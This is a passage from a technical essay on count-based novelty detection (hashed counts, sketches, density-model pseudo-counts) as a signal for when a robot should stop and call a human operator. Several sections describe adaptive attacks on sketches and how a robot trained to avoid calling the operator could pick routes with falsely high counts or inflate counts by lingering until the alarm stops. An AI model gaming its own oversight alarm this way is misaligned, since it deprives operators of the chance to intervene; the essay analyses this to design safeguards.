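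P(over-count) ≈ (1 − exp(−N/p))ˡ

Their experiments used six tables of about a million counters each. At that size, the chance that a new code gets a nonzero count is under one in a million after 100,000 distinct codes, 6% after a million and 96% after 5 million. A robot with very fine codes could produce a new code for almost every frame, and at ten frames a second it would reach 5 million in under six days. After that, an alarm triggered by a count of zero would almost never go off. Lengthening the code to avoid similarity collisions can therefore make the agent miss novelty again, this time because of collisions in the tables.

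An outsider can deliberately fill a table. *Enhancing Resiliency of Sketch-based Security via LSB Sharing-based Dynamic Late Merging* (2025) found that, in sketches that monitor network traffic, polluting half the counters with about 108,000 fake traffic flows multiplied the error by at least seven.

Table collisions are easier to prevent than similarity collisions. Tang and colleagues also tried six tables of 15 million counters, for which the formula gives a 0.05% chance that a new code looks familiar after 5 million codes. An exact dictionary eliminates this error but took 2.7 times as much computation in their tests. A robot that keeps the sketch can calculate the current chance of the error by multiplying together the shares of occupied counters in the six tables. None of this affects similarity collisions, which happen before the code reaches the table.

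### Averaging over many tables

Averaging counts over many random draws of planes makes the result depend less on any single draw. Luo and Shrivastava (2017), in *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)*, proposed a detector with 50 tables, each with its own 15 random planes and 32,768 counters, one for every possible 15-bit code. Each observation adds 1 to one counter in every table. A new point's score is the average of its 50 counters, and ACE flags the point if this score is far enough below the average score of the data. The tables use about 3.3 MB of memory, however much data is added.

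The expected score is the sum of (1 − θ/π)¹⁵ over all past points, where θ is the angle between each past point and the new one. An identical point contributes 1, a point 10 degrees away 0.42, a point 30 degrees away 0.06 and a point at right angles 0.00003. This weighting is called a kernel, and the sum is an unnormalised estimate of how densely past data surround the new point. Averaging makes the score more stable but does not change what it estimates. For the robot in the car park, a million frames at 30 degrees would still give an expected score of about 65,000.

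Luo and Shrivastava proved that the variance of the score is

(1/L) × [Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(i, j)]

Here L is the number of tables and qᵢ is the probability that past point i shares the new point's code in a given table. Cov(i, j) is positive if points i and j tend to share that code together. They argued that the covariances are almost always negative on real data, which would make the estimate very precise. On three datasets, the estimate was more accurate than one from a random sample of the same size. But they noted that similar points have positive covariances, and successive frames from a slow robot are very similar. Suppose 1,000 past frames lie 30 degrees from the new one, so the expected score is 65. With 50 tables, the standard deviation would be about 1 if the past frames shared the new frame's code independently of one another, and about 35 if they were all identical.

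ACE was a fast but not very accurate anomaly detector. Luo and Shrivastava compared it with 11 other methods on datasets of space-shuttle readings, images of objects and network traffic, flagging any point whose score was more than one standard deviation below the mean. The table compares ACE with LOF (local outlier factor), which was the most consistently accurate of the 12. LOF compares how crowded the data is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's nearest neighbours, and has to keep all the data.

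| Dataset | Anomalies | Caught by ACE | Normal points flagged by ACE | Caught by LOF | Normal points flagged by LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 879 | 31% | 19% | 43% | 12% |
| Object images | 1,508 | 23% | 14% | 34% | 8% |
| Network traffic | 1,055 | 38% | 4% | 50% | 2% |

ACE missed most of the anomalies in each dataset, and on the network data only 406 of its 22,160 alarms were correct. Luo and Shrivastava accepted the false alarms because a slower method could check them afterwards. But a later check can't recover an anomaly that ACE misses, and missed anomalies are the most harmful errors when an agent is deciding whether to defer. The single fixed threshold probably explains some of the misses, and the other methods missed many anomalies too. On the largest dataset, ACE took 23 seconds and the fastest rival about 24 minutes, so ACE might serve as one fast signal among several,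 but these results don't justify letting it decide alone when a robot may proceed.

Later detectors combined the buckets differently. *Neighborhood Density Estimation Using Space-Partitioning Based Hashing Schemes* (Jindal, 2023) describes FiRE (Finder of Rare Entities), which hashes each data point many times and combines the shares of the data that fall into that point's buckets. It was built to find rare cell types among tens of thousands of human cells. In a sample of about 68,000 blood cells, it gave its highest rarity scores to the rarest known type, which made up 0.3% of the sample.

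FiRE finds points that are far from all the data, but it can overlook local outliers, which are only slightly detached from a dense group. In a simulated example, FiRE missed the local outliers with 2 hash components per code but found them with 100. Jindal then developed FiRE.1 to detect both kinds of outlier and compared it with other leading detectors on about 1,000 datasets. FiRE.1 did especially well where local outliers were common. The robot encounters a local outlier when it stands a few centimetres too close to the edge of the loading dock and its view is almost like thousands of safe ones.

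Other research has made the codes faster to compute. A 256-bit SimHash code for a 307,200-pixel frame takes about 79 million multiplications. Verma and Pratap (2025), in *Faster and Space Efficient Indexing for Locality Sensitive Hashing*, replaced the dense random matrix with one that has a single non-zero entry per column, so the computation grows with the number of pixels but not the number of bits. They proved that more similar vectors are still more likely to share a code. The proof assumes a limit in which the vectors are much longer than the codes, so it gives less assurance for long codes and short vectors.

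### Inputs that depend on earlier answers

All the collision probabilities above refer to the random draw of the planes, for two inputs chosen before the draw. Once the robot has drawn its planes, any two frames either share a code or do not, and some very different frames will always share one. With 256 planes and 307,200 pixels, there are 306,944 independent directions in which a vector can move without changing any of the 256 numbers whose signs make up its code. According to the formula, such collisions are unlikely for frames chosen without regard to the planes. The formula does not cover frames chosen using earlier answers, because those answers can reveal where the planes lie.

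Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, studied a search structure that stores strings of bits and uses locality-sensitive hashing to find a stored string near a query. For any query fixed in advance, the structure has a small probability δ of failing to find a nearby string, so someone trying random queries would expect to need about 1/δ of them to find a failure. They gave an algorithm that uses the structure's answers to find a failure with far fewer queries. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ multiplied by the logarithm of the search distance. If δ is one in a million and the search distance is 1,000 bits, this product is about 200, compared with a million random queries, though the theorem also has a constant factor.

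Their algorithm starts with a query near an isolated stored string and flips the query's bits at random until the structure no longer finds that string. At least one hash function must depend on the last bit flipped. The algorithm keeps that flip, undoes the others and repeats. Each round leaves fewer hash functions that give the query and the stored string the same value, until none do, even though the two strings are still close.

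In a novelty count, this failure would make a familiar situation look new. The proof also requires an isolated string and a hash that samples bits directly, so it does not automatically apply to SimHash. On most of the datasets tested, including handwritten digits and records of web use, the algorithm could reliably force a failure only at distances much larger than the one the structure is guaranteed to cover.

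Research on linear sketches is mathematically closer to SimHash. A linear sketch compresses a vector x to a vector Ax with fewer entries, and SimHash keeps only the signs of those entries. Linear sketches are often used to estimate the length (norm) of x. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that someone who chooses inputs in response to earlier estimates can make any linear sketch unreliable for this purpose after a number of inputs that grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch.

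At a fixed accuracy, a sketch of k numbers can handle exponentially many inputs if they do not depend on its answers. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) shows that if they do, about k² inputs are enough to force errors on nearly half of a batch, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 256, that is about 65,000 inputs. The result holds even if the program that answers has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and changes its method after every question. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (2022) gives an attack of similar size on CountSketch, which is related to the count-min sketch but can underestimate counts as well as overestimate them.

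Inputs can depend on earlier answers even when nobody is attacking the system. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of recommendation systems, whose users react to what they see and so shape the next round of data. It also describes a simple process that makes a standard estimate of length badly wrong. The process goes through n possible items one at a time and keeps an item only if adding it raises the estimate noticeably. The true squared length is then at most n, but the estimate grows in proportion to n to the power 1.5. With 10,000 items, the estimate would be too high by a factor of about 100, up to a constant factor.

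Someone who has only watched a system in normal use may also be able to mislead it. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) attacked sketches that estimate the number of distinct items in a set. One batch of queries, all chosen before any were answered, was enough to construct sets whose size the sketch overestimated or underestimated by 40%. An attacker might therefore be able to use an ordinary log of a robot's frames and counts, although the paper did not test novelty counts.

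### Defences

A secret key can help defend against attackers who look for table collisions. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, considered a spammer who tests sender addresses to find ones that a Bloom filter wrongly accepts. Their defence scrambles every item before it reaches the filter, using a keyed pseudorandom permutation, which no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random rearrangement. The attacker's chance of finding a new false match is then almost the same as the chance that an item fixed in advance is a false match, and the filter needs only enough extra memory to store the key. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (2024) extends the approach to filters that include a trained model, and to attackers who choose only some of the queries.

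A robot could scramble its hash codes in this way before looking them up. The scrambling has to come after SimHash, because SimHash relies on similar frames having similar vectors, and scrambling the frames first would destroy that similarity. The key therefore does not reduce similarity collisions.

A more general defence uses independent copies of the whole structure. It combines the answers of some or all of the copies, and can add noise so that no answer reveals much about the random choices in any one copy. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) explains that about √t copies are enough to answer t queries that depend on earlier answers, so about 1,000 copies are enough for a million decisions. Woodruff and Zhou give such a guarantee for looking up the count of a single item, with memory that grows roughly as the square root of the number of lookups. A thousand copies of ACE's tables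 would take up 3.3 GB, which a robot could easily store. They would make the kernel-weighted density more trustworthy, but the car park would still have a high score if the kernel gives too much weight to frames 30 degrees away.

### When the agent chooses where to go

An agent that uses its own counts also chooses inputs based on earlier answers. The theorems above are about queries to data structures, not exploration bonuses or deferral, so the rest of this section is inference from those theorems and the collision formulas.

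Suppose that the robot can reach a shelf by 100 routes, all unfamiliar, and that its count-min sketch holds a million distinct codes. Each route has about a 6% chance of looking familiar by mistake. This is also the chance of a missed novelty if the operator picks the route without consulting the counts. But if the robot picks, and its training has taught it to prefer routes that don't require calling the operator, it will look for a route with a high count. The chance that at least one of the 100 routes has a high count by mistake is 99.9%. The sketch is as accurate as before, but the robot's choice now depends on the sketch's errors, and the 6% figure applies only to a route chosen independently of those errors.

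An exploration bonus also tends to correct counts that are too low, because it sends the agent to those places, while counts that are too high persist. After long training, the remaining errors would tend to make new places look familiar. An agent that used the same table to decide when to defer would be subject to the same errors.

The collision formula therefore no longer gives the robot's error rate, although an ordinary robot is less dangerous to its own counts than a deliberate attacker. The robot can reach only the frames that its surroundings offer, and most learning chooses inputs much less carefully than the algorithms in these papers do. One precaution would be to plan with one set of tables and check the chosen route against a second set, which has its own random planes and is not used in planning. In the example, the second set would bring the chance of a miss back to about 6%.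 If the robot also learns from which routes fail this check, its choices will gradually come to depend on the second set as well, and it will need new tables.

Repeated exposure alone can turn off the alarm, because the algorithm adds 1 for every recorded state, regardless of what happens there or who is in control. Suppose the robot stops at the edge of the loading dock because the count is zero, and calls the operator. While it waits, its camera records ten frames a second. The view barely changes, so most of the frames share a code, and the count for that code passes a threshold of 20 in a little over two seconds. The alarm then stops, although the robot has learned nothing about driving near an edge.

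The same thing can happen in small steps. With 32-bit codes, a view 1 degree from the present one has an 84% chance of sharing its code. If the robot lingers at a permitted spot, it raises the count of the spot just ahead, moves there and lingers again. It may reach the edge without meeting a count below the threshold, because its own approach produced all of the apparent familiarity. Averaging over many tables would make this more likely, because it removes the occasional sharp boundary where a single table would have stopped the robot.

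Freezing the counts before the robot starts work would prevent both, but the robot would keep calling the operator about places that have since become routine. A less drastic rule would add to a place's count only after the operator has approved what the robot did there, and at most once per trip.

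## How density models produce pseudo-counts

A density model assigns each camera frame a probability instead of counting visits in buckets. This probability rises when the model trains on the frame again. Bellemare and colleagues turned the rise into a pseudo-count by calculating the visit count that would produce the same rise in an ordinary table of frequencies.

Let ρ be the frame's probability now and ρ′ its probability after one more round of training on it. In a table, a frame seen N times out of n has a frequency of N/n, and another sighting changes this to (N + 1)/(n + 1). The pseudo-count comes from setting the model's two probabilities equal to these frequencies:

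ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, so there are two equations and two unknowns. Substituting N = ρn into the second equation gives n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.001 and ρ′ is 0.0011, then N is 0.001 × 0.9989 / 0.0001, or about 10, and n is about 10,000. Neither number has to match the robot's log, which may contain a million frames, none identical to this one. If the model is a table of frequencies, the formula returns the exact count. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that a table of hashed counts also corresponds to a density model, so the hashing method of Tang and colleagues fits the same framework.

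The probability of a whole image is tiny, so 1 − ρ′ is almost exactly 1 and only the relative rise matters. Prediction gain, written PG, is the rise in the logarithm of the probability, ln ρ′ − ln ρ, and

N ≈ 1/(eᴾᴳ − 1)

A frame whose probability doubles has a pseudo-count of 1, a 10% rise gives 10, and a 1% rise gives 100. These values are the same whether the probability started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The pseudo-count therefore depends on the relative increase in probability rather than the raw probability, which is an unreliable measure of familiarity because image models can give unfamiliar kinds of picture higher probabilities than familiar ones.

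The formula needs a model that is learning-positive, meaning that training on a frame never lowers that frame's probability. The count would be negative if the probability fell and infinite if it stayed the same. In a table, the change in probability fades only after a great many visits, but with a neural network the probability can also stay the same because the network learned nothing from the frame, which makes the count infinite too.

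Bellemare and colleagues also linked the pseudo-count to information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the weights a model gives to rival hypotheses. For a mixture of learning-positive models, the information gain is at most PG, which is at most 1/N. So at a pseudo-count of 100, the model can gain at most 0.01 units of information from seeing the frame once more. That information is about what frames look like, so the robot can't use it to predict what will happen if it drives forward.

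### When pseudo-counts follow real visits

As the number of observations grows, the ratio of a frame's pseudo-count to its true count approaches

(r/ṙ) × (1 − μr)/(1 − μ)

Here μ is the frame's long-run share of all observations, and r is the model's probability for the frame divided by μ. The term ṙ measures how fast the model learns relative to a table of exact frequencies. It is the change in the model's probability for the frame after another sighting, divided by the change in the table's frequency for it. The theorem assumes that r and ṙ settle at fixed values and that ṙ is positive.

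For a rare frame, the second factor is close to 1, so the ratio is about r/ṙ. If the model assigns the frame half its true frequency and learns about it twice as fast as the table would, the pseudo-count is a quarter of the true count. Because r and ṙ can differ between frames, two places that the robot has visited 1,000 times each could have pseudo-counts of 250 and 1,000, and no single conversion factor would correct both.

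The model's updates must also shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, because one more observation changes an entry in a table of observed frequencies by about 1/n. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of a model that moves its probabilities a fraction n^(−2/3) of the way towards each new observation. Its probabilities converge on the true frequencies, but its pseudo-counts fall further and further behind the true counts. For a frame that makes up 1% of a million observations, the true count is 10,000 and the pseudo-count is about 100. After a billion observations, the true count is 10 million and the pseudo-count is about 10,000. A model that always moved a thousandth of the way would give this frame a pseudo-count of about 10, however many observations it had seen.

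The theorem applies only to frames that keep recurring. A frame that the robot has never met has a true count of zero, so the ratio is undefined. The pseudo-count can also be badly wrong for frames that become ever rarer. Many models add a small imaginary count to every state to avoid probabilities of zero. The proofs include a case where real visits to a state grow like ln n but the imaginary count grows like √n, so the pseudo-count follows the imaginary count. After a million observations, ln n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. Constant factors aside, a place with 14 real visits would have a pseudo-count of about 1,000.

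Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts in the Atari game Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a busy road. They wanted to know how well the counts track an infrequent event, the chicken reaching the top of the screen, and used the chicken's starting position for comparison. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. Their simple density model, CTS (context tree switching), predicts each pixel from nearby pixels. The cars were in different places at each crossing, so the model had to generalize.

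The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first arrival. It then grew roughly in line with real arrivals and stayed below the count for the starting position, despite the abrupt changes in behaviour. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and their ratio was different. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, a ratio of about 109 to 1. The pseudo-count for the top also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken stood at the bottom for 250,000 frames, because the two scenes look partly alike. An alarm based on this count would therefore be slightly less likely to go off at the top after the wait. The published counts are averages over 10,000 frames, so they don't show how far the count for any single frame might be off.

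Bellemare and colleagues note that their density model learned much faster than the network that chose the actions. Even if the counts were exact, a robot built this way could have a high count for a new aisle well before it had learned to drive there.

### A fixed threshold and a slow learner

Suppose a neural density model is given a frame unlike any it has trained on, and one update raises the frame's probability by only 1%. The pseudo-count is then about 100, even though the robot has never been to that place. If the robot calls the operator whenever the count is below 20, it will continue without calling.

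A threshold of 20 tests whether one update raises the probability by more than 5%. The size of that rise depends partly on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. For small updates, the rise is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth would increase this frame's count from 100 to about 1,000 with no change in the robot's experience.

When the input is an image, the count is also extremely sensitive to small changes in each pixel's probability, because the model multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels together. For a frame of 42 by 42 pixels (1,764 in total), an average improvement of 0.0006% per pixel gives a count of about 100, while an improvement of 0.1% gives a count of 0.2.

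The robot's owner could try to calibrate the threshold with frames whose history is known. This would help if unfamiliar frames consistently showed larger rises than familiar ones, even if the scale were wrong. It would not help with a new frame that the network is slow to learn, because its 1% rise matches that of a frame the robot has seen 100 times. The right threshold may also change as training continues.

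Ostrovski and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The theory requires the model to train exactly once on each state in the order the agent meets them, to have a prediction gain that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and to be learning-positive. They could meet the first requirement, and found that training on frames in order worked about as well as training in random order.

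The second conflicted with what the network needed. Among the schedules they tried, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and one that fell as 1/√n gave the best predictions. They kept the constant rate and multiplied the prediction gain by c/√n instead, with c usually at 0.1. They chose this correction because it gave the best exploration in hard games, and did not fit it to true counts. The network also broke the third demand, because an update can overshoot and make a frame less probable. They replaced negative gains with zero, so that

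N = 1/(exp(c × PG₊/√n) − 1)

where PG₊ is the gain after this replacement.

Under this formula, a new frame whose probability rises by 1% has a count of about 100,000 after 10,000 updates and about a million after a million updates, although the robot has never been to the place it shows in either case. To bring the count below 20 after a million updates, a single update would have to multiply the frame's probability by about 10²¹². If the update overshoots and lowers the frame's probability, the count is infinite. An exploring agent would then only lose one bonus, but a robot that uses the count to decide when to defer would go through an unfamiliar doorway without calling.

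PixelCNN's numbers still carried information. In Pong, its prediction error jumped at a distinctive green frame that sometimes appears at the start of an episode. An agent with PixelCNN bonuses reached a higher maximum score than one with CTS bonuses in 52 of 57 Atari games. With another agent, Ostrovski and colleagues saved time by computing the bonus on a random quarter of the steps, and it still improved exploration on many games. Skipping that many steps would be much harder to justify in an alarm for unfamiliar states.

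### Counting features separately

*Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) applies the density model to features instead of pixels. A feature might be whether a certain shape appears in a certain part of the screen. The model uses the same features that the agent uses to estimate the value of its actions. It treats them as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a frame. A feature value seen N times in t frames has probability (N + ½)/(t + 1).

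After three frames with the features (0, 1, 0), the unseen combination (1, 1, 0) has a probability of about 0.1 and (1, 0, 1) about 0.002. This ranking is sensible because the first shares two features with the past frames and the second shares none. Martin and colleagues proved that a simplified count, t times the probability, is at most the sum, over all past frames, of the share of features that each has in common with the new frame. A frame that has almost nothing in common with the past must therefore have a low count, unless the log is very long. With a million past frames that each share 1% of their features with the new one, this upper limit is 10,000.

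Multiplying the probabilities of separate features can make a dangerous new combination look familiar. Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 frames of a lane, 500 with a forklift but no person and 500 with a person but no forklift. The model gives each feature a probability of one half and multiplies them, so a forklift and a person together get a probability of one quarter. The full pseudo-count formula then gives about 375 for a scene that isn't in the log. With 20 features, each present in half of the 1,000 frames, there are over a million possible combinations, and the robot can have seen at most 1,000 of them. Every combination, seen or unseen, has a pseudo-count of about 50, because the formula reflects how common each feature is on its own.

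The same approach can raise false alarms when features vary in ways that don't matter. In Freeway, with the bonus strength used for the other games, the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new arrangements of traffic. It scored 0, while the same agent without the bonus scored 29.9. A slightly weaker bonus solved this. A deferring robot in a busy loading bay could similarly call the operator about every new arrangement of pallets.

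### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided density models. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips a coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with the state. They train a neural network, the Coin Flip Network, to predict the flip from the state. Because the flips are random, the network can't predict them, and the prediction with the smallest squared error for a state is the average of all the flips stored with it.

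This average contains the count. Let x₁ to xₙ be the flips from n visits, and z their average. Then

z² = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ

In n terms of the sum, a flip is multiplied by itself, giving 1. Every other term is the product of two independent flips, which are as likely to differ as to agree, so it averages 0. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n², or 1/n. For example, two visits have four equally likely outcomes, with average flips of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the mean of their squares is 1/2.

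One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so Lobel and colleagues flip 20 at each visit and average the 20 squares. For a state visited n times, the variance of the result is (2/n² − 2/n³)/20. When n is large, the estimate of 1/n typically has an error of about 32%, even if the network has trained perfectly. A state with 20 visits will often have an estimated count between 15 and 29, and one with only 10 visits has roughly a 3% chance of an estimate above 20. Querying the network again would not help, because it was trained on the same stored flips. With 2,000 coins, the typical error would fall to about 3% if the network could still learn all the averages.

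The error is worse for a state that differs greatly from anything in training. The network's output for such a state tends to be close to zero, which corresponds to an enormous count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, random network that is never trained, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. But they set the scale using states the agent has already seen, so a very unusual input could still produce a much smaller output and therefore a higher count.

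Their analysis of a linear version shows how it generalizes. Without the second network, their formula gives the unseen pair of forklift and person a count of 250. Halving every input quadruples the count, so a camera that lost half its light would make every place look four times as familiar. The networks in their experiments were not linear and may behave differently.

The Coin Flip Network did well in direct tests against true counts. In one test, an agent moved around a 42 by 42 grid and received only images of the grid, while the experimenters recorded its actual visits to each state. After 100,000 steps, the Coin Flip Network's bonuses were close to the correct 1/√n, where n is the true visit count. PixelCNN's bonuses were on the wrong scale and were the same for states visited once and states visited 25 times. Random network distillation followed the trend better than PixelCNN but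 with much more scatter than the Coin Flip Network. The ranking was similar in tests with images of a simulated taxi, which had a small version where a random policy visited about 900 states and a larger one where it visited about 6,500.

These are the best results for any of the pseudo-counts here, but they cover only states the agent had visited at least once, and deferral depends most on states it has never visited. Without the second network and a scheme that trains more often on rare states, the estimates were accurate for states seen more than five times but inaccurate for very novel ones.

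The amount of memory also matters because the network learns from a store of past states. When a small store discards old states, familiar places can look new again. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million states and reserved 160 GB of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments.

Researchers have since tried several other ways to avoid density models. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) derives an unbiased estimate of 1/n from random networks instead of coins. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* returns to discrete codes but gets them from a trained network instead of a fixed hash. *SUN* (2026) counts how many stored samples lie within a fixed radius of each other. A new sample's count is its number of neighbours plus one, and each neighbour's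 count goes up by one. This makes the definition of "similar" explicit, but someone still has to choose the radius and the features used to measure distance.

### Why game scores say little about the counts

Most of the evidence for pseudo-counts comes from game scores. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared several exploration bonuses by adding each to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, where the agent takes a random action on a small share of steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

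In Montezuma's Revenge, agents using CTS counts, PixelCNN counts or random network distillation each averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline. In the other six games with hard exploration and sparse rewards, the bonuses brought no visible gain, and in Gravitar the baseline clearly beat them. Across the whole set of games, gains in a few roughly cancelled losses in others. After 50 million frames, the agent with CTS counts scored 19,228 points in Seaquest, compared with 4,916 for the baseline, but only 4.6 in Robotank, compared with 62.2. Neither tuning the bonuses on different games nor training for a billion frames on a smaller set of games changed the overall result.

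This doesn't show that the counts were wrong. Rainbow already replays rare, important experiences more often, so Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest the bonuses may have been redundant. An accurate count can also lower a score by drawing the agent towards places that are new but worthless.

High scores are equally weak evidence that the counts were right. In the experiments of Lobel and colleagues, the Coin Flip Network, PixelCNN and random network distillation performed about equally well in Montezuma's Revenge, despite large differences in their accuracy on the grid. One reason is that researchers tune the strength of the bonus, β, to get the best score. Ali Taïga and colleagues, for example, tried eight values of β for CTS, from 0.0001 to 0.5. If every count were 100 times too high, every bonus would be a tenth of its proper size, and a tenfold increase in β would restore the bonuses. A robot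 that compares its counts with a fixed threshold of 20 has no β to adjust, and would treat a place it had visited once as though it had been there 100 times.

Recent work on language models also relies on task scores. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the Coin Flip Network to count pairs of prompts and responses, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses it to reward unfamiliar lines of reasoning. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tree search, in which a model tries many continuations of its reasoning and visits the less explored ones more often. With exact counts, two wordings of the same idea are separate branches, much as two nearly identical camera frames are separate states. Replacing exact counts with pseudo-counts in both training and use raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks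 by 4.96 percentage points for one model and 4.37 for another.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the counts themselves, with much less impressive results. Branches with similar meanings tended to have similar counts, but the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.36. After 16 extra updates on one branch, the counts of related branches rose by 5.5% and those of unrelated branches fell by 3.2%, though a true visit count can never fall. The counts were good enough to improve a search, where a wrong choice wastes some computing time, but they would be a poor basis for deciding when a model should stop and ask a human.

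## Why high probability density does not establish familiarity

Computing a pseudo-count takes an extra round of training on the current frame. A simpler alarm would skip this and use the density model's probability itself, so the robot would carry on when the probability is high and call the operator when it is low. This assumes that an input with high density must resemble the training data. That inference fails badly for images, even though training raises the density of the training data and, because the total probability is fixed at 1, has to lower the density elsewhere.

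### House numbers that outrank the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the inference with Glow. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns an image into noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's exact density. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it new CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

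They measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 here). A lower figure means a higher density. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house-number images averaged 2.389. The difference of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house-number image therefore had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, the kind Glow had trained on.

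Almost the whole set of house numbers had shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images did not cause this. The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when it was trained on faces and tested on house numbers. PixelCNN, which Ostrovski and colleagues used for pseudo-counts, had the same fault. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same reversals.

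Reversing the alarm to flag high densities would not help, because a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density. Images of a single flat colour received the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10. If cardboard covered the lens of a warehouse robot with this kind of alarm, the robot might well treat the view as more familiar than any aisle.

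### High density in a tiny volume

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region's probability is its average density multiplied by its volume. In high dimensions, the volumes of regions can differ enormously. For example, each sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions consists of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre and falls in proportion to exp(−r²/2) at distance r. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared draws that average 1 each, so samples typically lie about √1000, or 31.6, from the centre. About 95% of them are between 30.2 and 33.0 away, and only about one in ten million is within 28.

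The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample. Samples still almost never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Data from another source might have the same centre but half the spread. It would lie about 15.8 from the centre, where the density is about 10¹⁶³ times that of genuine samples, although the Gaussian would practically never produce such data. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar relationship between images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images: the average pixel values are similar, but the house numbers have less variance. Their approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow showed that this is enough to give house numbers the higher density, whatever parameters the network has learned. As the calculation predicts, moving an image's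 pixels closer to mid-grey raised its density.

One remedy is a typicality test, which flags an input if its log density is far from the training average in either direction. This would catch the centre of the Gaussian and the data with half the spread. But it would pass a point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 are zero, because the density there is typical, even though no genuine sample looks like that. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.86 for house numbers but 0.37 for faces, which is worse than chance.

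### Densities that change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the inference can fail even if the model has learned the true density exactly. Suppose that an engineer records z = f(x) instead of x, where f is smooth and invertible, so no information is lost. The density then changes to

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of f's derivatives replaces f′(x). The density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart.

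For example, let x be the reading of a brightness sensor, between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The engineer could equally well store x² or x⁴:

| Stored value | Density at a reading of 0.5 | Density at a reading of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x⁴ | 2.0 | 0.62 |

A robot that stores x would treat a reading of 0.5 as more unusual than 0.9, and one that stores x⁴ would do the opposite. Yet the probability that the reading falls between any two given brightness levels is the same in every row. The typicality test doesn't help either, because every reading in the x² row has the same density and so passes.

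Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable invertible transformation of the inputs can rank them by density in practically any order. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The choice of coordinates can greatly affect density even when nobody is trying to fool an alarm. Dauncey and colleagues switched 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The change in density ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, so the density gap between two images could change by more than the 1.075 bits that separated house numbers from CIFAR-10.

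A stronger objection is that digital images are discrete. Relabelling discrete frames doesn't change their probabilities, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not apply directly to them. They reply that someone still has to decide which inputs to treat as the same value, and that this decision affects the probabilities. A hash that sorts frames into buckets involves the same decision.

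### Why simple images benefit

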